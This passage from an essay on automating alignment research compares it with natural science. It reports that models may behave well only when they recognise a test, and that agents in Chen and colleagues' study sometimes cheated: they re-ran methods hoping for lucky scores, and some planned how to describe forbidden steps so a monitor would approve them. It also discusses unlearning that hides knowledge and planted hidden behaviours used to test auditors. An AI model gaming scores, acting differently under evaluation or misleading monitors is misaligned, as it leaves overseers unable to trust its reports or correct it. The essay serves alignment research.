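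Chen and colleagues also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that an automated researcher is most dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets its errors through. The danger does not depend on bad intentions. If people reward an agent for convincing explanations, it will tend to produce them, and people choose the concepts that make an explanation convincing.

### Studying something that may recognise the test

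King says one reason science suits AI is that nature is honest. Experiments can be noisy and hard to interpret, but the physical world does not try to mislead whoever is measuring it. A planet moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching.

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves well only in the test, more data of the same kind would not help, and a quantity such as "honesty" inferred from those data would describe only how the model behaves in tests. Chen and colleagues were concerned enough about this to reject methods that made their larger models more likely to notice an evaluation.

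An automated alignment researcher may also mislead people. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents planned how to describe a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods in the main results came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is limited reassurance about agents that try harder.

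Alignment researchers, on the other hand, can experiment on their subject more freely than physicists can. They can copy a model, give it the same prompt a thousand times, or switch off one neuron and leave the rest untouched, whereas nobody can remove Jupiter and run the solar system again. Such interventions help to rule out scrambled variables. They were awkward to carry out on the pendulum, but in a network they take a line of code.

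Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal what tests of its behaviour miss. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and test them by asking questions the model should no longer be able to answer. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after unlearning in models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

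Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether a method finds it, as Shone and Dunlap did with their auditor. This is alignment's version of rediscovery and has the same weakness, but it allows a direct test of automated concept-building. One team could plant many different kinds of behaviour in models, and an agent that knew nothing about them could propose quantities to measure. If a quantity the agent invented for the first few models also exposed the behaviours in the rest, it would have done for alignment roughly what mass did for balls A and C.
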